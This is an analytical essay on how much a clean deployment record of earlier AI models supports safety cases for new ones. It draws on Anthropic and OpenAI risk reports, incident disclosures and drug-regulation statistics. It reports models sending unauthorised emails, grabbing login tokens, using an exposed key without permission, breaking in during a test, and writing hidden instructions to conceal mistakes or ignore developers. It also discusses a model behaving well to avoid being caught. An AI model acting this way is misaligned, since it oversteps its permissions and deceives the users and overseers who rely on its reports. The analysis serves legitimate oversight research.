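Anthropic's (2025) pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4 left out most evidence from after the model's release so that the analysis could also cover later models. Its outside reviewer, METR (2025), still relied partly on experience with previous models when it judged that Opus 4 was unlikely to be doing misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal, though it thought this was possible in theory.

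In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used the track record of earlier models as part of its safety case for Opus 4.6. It argued that customers had used Opus 4.5 and earlier models so widely, including for high-stakes work, that a model coherently pursuing misaligned goals would probably have given warning signs. Because Opus 4.6 was similar in training and capabilities, Anthropic concluded that it was very unlikely to have such goals. Anthropic combined this argument with its alignment tests and with evidence that the model could not hide its goals from those tests, and said that none of these was sufficient alone.

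A clean record is much stronger evidence against a pervasive tendency than against a rare one. Suppose earlier models took 200 million unsupervised actions and people report one failure in twenty. A misaligned goal that led to a harmful action once in 100,000 actions would have produced about 100 reports. One that did so once in 10 million actions would have produced one report on average, with a 37% chance of none. Anthropic concedes that its case is weaker against misbehaviour that appears only in particular contexts.

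The clean record also covered only coherent misaligned goals, the failure that Anthropic was looking for. The system card for Opus 4.6, which the February report reproduces, mentions that the model sent unauthorised emails in rare instances and aggressively acquired login tokens during internal use. That record would therefore do little to reassure a customer worried about an agent that oversteps its instructions.

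Anthropic says the argument depends on experience with a similar model that was not dramatically less capable, and on a clear view of how people used that model. It says the argument would fail for a model that decided it could not risk being caught and so behaved well for months. It adds that tampering with the training data could make a new model differ from its predecessor.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, gave the argument from similarity less weight because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases. It also noted that people used Mythos Preview more autonomously than any earlier model, which further weakens the fourth premise. The update rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for previous models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that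 in August the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

The August report also argues that a model that attempts harm will probably try more than once, and that monitoring will probably catch at least one attempt. If a monitor catches half of all attempts, it has a 97% chance of catching at least one of five. This argument works for harm that builds up over many attempts, and Anthropic applies it mainly to reversible threats. It would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database on the first attempt.

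One of the incidents, the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, happened before Anthropic published its February report, but the company didn't find it until August. This shows that a developer can honestly report a clean record while its own logs contain a serious failure, so the third premise needs evidence too. The break-in doesn't refute the February claim, since it took place in a test and did not require a coherent misaligned goal.

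### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. If each level also brings new behaviour, a long clean record at the previous level cannot rule that behaviour out.

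According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company. Most of the measures it describes, such as attacking the sandbox to find gaps and pausing a run automatically after an alert, would protect against a harmful model regardless of how earlier models had behaved. Deployment history has a clearer role in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists insights from other deployed models among the inputs to its risk assessments.

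In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and relies more on the model's alignment as the model gains access. A clean record at one stage therefore doesn't by itself show that the model will be safe at the next, because the sandbox may have prevented failures that the model would otherwise have caused. OpenAI had already seen its long-running model fail during internal use in ways that its tests had missed.

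### The discount applies to both sides

Suppose a new model has had its first reported failure and older models have had none. A critic says the new model must be worse, because the older ones never did this. The company replies that people used the older models too little for such a rare failure to appear. Later, in the safety case for its next model, the company cites the older models' clean record as evidence that its training produces safe models.

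The critic's argument and the safety case depend on the same number. Let r again be the chance that an unsupervised action leads to a reported failure, and E₀ the older models' exposure. If the older models had the tendency, the chance of a clean record was exp(−rE₀). If they lacked it, the chance was 1. The clean record therefore favours the view that they lacked it by

exp(rE₀) to 1

For a given r, the critic's likelihood ratio is also exp(rE₀), because the new model's reports are equally probable whether the tendency is new or old. These reports cancel out, so only the absence of reports for the older models affects the ratio. The table uses r = 1 in 200 million, as in the running example.

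| Older models' exposure | Evidence that they lacked the tendency | Evidence that the new model introduced it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million actions | 1.05 to 1 | 1.05 to 1 |
| 200 million actions | 2.7 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 600 million actions | 20 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| 1 billion actions | 150 to 1 | 150 to 1 |

If the company is right that 10 million actions were too few to reveal the failure, the older models' record gives almost no support to its safety case. If it treats a billion clean actions as good evidence, it has to accept that a failure in the new model probably reflects a real change, unless it has other evidence, such as a replay in which an older model fails in the same way.

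Growth in use makes a clean record even weaker as a forecast. By the rule of three, a clean record is compatible with a rate of up to three expected reports over the exposure so far. If use has doubled every three months for years and continues to do so, the next twelve months will bring 15 times all the exposure to date. The same rate would then produce up to 45 expected reports, or 900 failures if people report one in twenty. These figures don't depend on the amount of past exposure, so a developer can't reduce them by citing a large total.

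### Carrying a supervised record over to unsupervised use

Suppose an older model took 100 million consequential actions, 90 million with confirmation and 10 million unsupervised, and nobody reported a harmful one. Its developer now wants to let a similar model take 100 million actions without confirmation.

If users refused a share s of harmful proposals without recording the refusals, each confirmed action again counts as 1 − s unsupervised actions, so the older model's exposure was equivalent to 10 million + 90 million × (1 − s) unsupervised actions. With a report probability of 0.05, the upper limit on p is 3 / (0.05 × exposure).

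| Harmful proposals users refused | Equivalent unsupervised exposure | Upper limit on p | Failures the limit allows in the new use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | 1 in 1.7 million | 60 |
| 13.6% | 88 million | 1 in 1.5 million | 68 |
| 60% | 46 million | 1 in 770,000 | 130 |
| 90% | 19 million | 1 in 320,000 | 320 |
| All | 10 million | 1 in 170,000 | 600 |

A clean record is weaker evidence about unsupervised use the more careful the users were. If users refused at the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's paid testers, the record applies almost unchanged to unsupervised use, because the prompts were preventing so little. A developer that credits careful human review for its good record has a weaker case, since it is about to remove that review.

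This changes if the developer logs refusals. Suppose users refused 90% of harmful proposals and staff would have recognised every such refusal, but the log contains none. Detection is then almost certain across the 81 million confirmed actions, and the upper limit falls to about 1 in 27 million. At that rate, the new use would be expected to produce at most four failures, compared with 320. Supervised use can therefore provide better evidence than unsupervised use, but only if there is a record of what people refused and why.

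Correcting for refusals cannot solve the separate problem of longer runs. The failure in the earlier example can happen only after the 200th action of a run. If confirmation kept the older model's runs to an average of 20 actions, only about 3,500 of its 100 million actions came that late, so the developer has almost no track record for long runs. If the new model's runs average 80 actions, about 8 million of its actions will come that late. Even if users had approved everything, the clean record would be consistent with about 140,000 failures of this kind by the new model.

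### How medicine treats a clean trial

Drug regulators expect approval trials to miss rare harms. If none of the 1,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be about 1 in 330, which would mean 3,000 cases among a million users. The drug stays the same after approval, so a warning issued later is normally about a harm that was present from the start but hadn't been detected.

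*Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen et al., 2002) studied 548 drugs approved in the United States between 1975 and 1999. Of these, 56 (10.2%) later received a boxed warning, the most serious kind, or were withdrawn from the market. Allowing for the shorter time in which problems with newer drugs could surface, the paper estimated that a drug had a 20% chance of receiving a boxed warning or being withdrawn over 25 years. Half of the withdrawals came within two years of a drug's introduction, but it took seven years for half of all the warnings and withdrawals combined to occur.

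*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs and biological products approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. It found new safety events for 71 of them (32%), with the first event coming a median of 4.2 years after approval. The percentage is higher than for older drugs, but this does not show that newer drugs were more dangerous, because the study also counted the regulator's safety communications, which made up 59 of the 123 events.

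Regulators respond by continuing to collect evidence after approval. In the United States, manufacturers must report serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days of learning of them. A 2007 law allows the Food and Drug Administration to order further studies and changes to a drug's label. The agency also runs Sentinel, a system that searches insurance claims and medical records. Those data include patients who took a drug and came to no harm, so they can be used to estimate how often the drug causes harm. Most records of agent failures lack the equivalent count of uses without a failure.

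Lasser and colleagues advised doctors to prefer an older drug when it works as well as a new one. The same advice would be less reliable for agents. Many more people have usually taken the older drug than the new one, but when agent use doubles every three months, a model released three months ago may already have done as much work as all earlier models combined.

### When "it was always there" becomes an excuse

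A company could misuse the exposure argument by answering every new failure with the claim that the tendency was always there, as if that made the failure acceptable. Without the argument, though, users may blame each release for failures that its predecessors shared, and then ignore a warning about a release that really is worse.

The published debate touches on this question but does not address first-report dates. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that some people asked which part of the behaviour of OpenAI's long-running model was unexpected. He thinks the question is fair, but also a sign that people have grown numb to misaligned models and respond only when one causes a practical problem. He quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who rejects both alarmism and complacency and calls for careful measurement, monitoring and transparency. Mowshowitz replies that some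 alarm is warranted.

His worry about repeated patching applies to old tendencies. He argues that developers who use each incident to find the underlying problem can make progress, while those who fix one symptom after another are "sitting on a time bomb". If a tendency has survived several model releases, the developer's training has repeatedly failed to remove it. The developer also has to reconsider any earlier safety case that relied on those models' clean records.

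False alarms can also do harm. A customer who goes back to the previous model after a first report may find that it has the same tendency, as well as others that the new model had lost. For example, while training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that some instances had written instructions into their working summaries to hide mistakes from the user. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, OpenAI detected this in 2.15% of the monitored summaries for Sol and 0.27% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. These rates are from training, and comparing them assumes that the monitor worked equally well on both models, but a customer who returned to Sol because of an unrelated first report might well be worse off.

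A customer deciding whether to disconnect an agent from a live database needs to know how likely a loss is now and how bad it would be, not when the tendency began.

### Data that would let outsiders check

Companies already hold most of the evidence needed to determine whether a failure is new. If they published four kinds of data, outsiders could check their claims.

| Data to publish | What outsiders could check |
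|---|---|
| Exposure by model version and permission mode, with automated checks listed separately | How surprising an older model's clean record is, and whether it came from supervised work |
| Denied proposals, by model version, and the share that someone reviewed | Whether the tendency existed before it caused harm |
| Date of the first occurrence found in a log search, with the period searched and the share of known cases the search caught | How long the failure went unnoticed |
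| Replays on older models, including the failing model's own replay and the number of attempts | Whether the older models fail in the same situation |

A company could share some exposure data without revealing commercially sensitive totals. An analyst needs only the share of exposure that came after the release to calculate how strongly the timing of reports supports the hypothesis that a tendency is new. Setting an upper limit on a failure rate requires totals, but a company could show those to an outside reviewer in confidence. METR (2026) is a precedent, since it reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6.

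In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of AI misbehaviour and set itself deadlines for disclosing future ones. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* lists the deadlines as six business days for a case that is ready to disclose and up to 12 for one that needs further review, with a slower track for complicated cases. The deadlines are voluntary and can shorten only the time between an internal report and a public one.

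Mediafax gives both the incident date and the discovery date for two of the six cases. An agent used an exposed access key without permission on May 15, and OpenAI found out ten days later. An unreleased model wrote instructions to ignore its developers into its own summaries on July 18, and OpenAI found out after 22 days. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the same discovery date, May 25, for at least three of the six cases. A single review most likely found them together, so the shared date should not be used as evidence that the incidents began at the same time.

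OpenAI warns that the six cases do not measure how often its models misbehave. To show how often they do, it would have to publish how many runs it searched, for which models, and how many similar cases the search would have missed.
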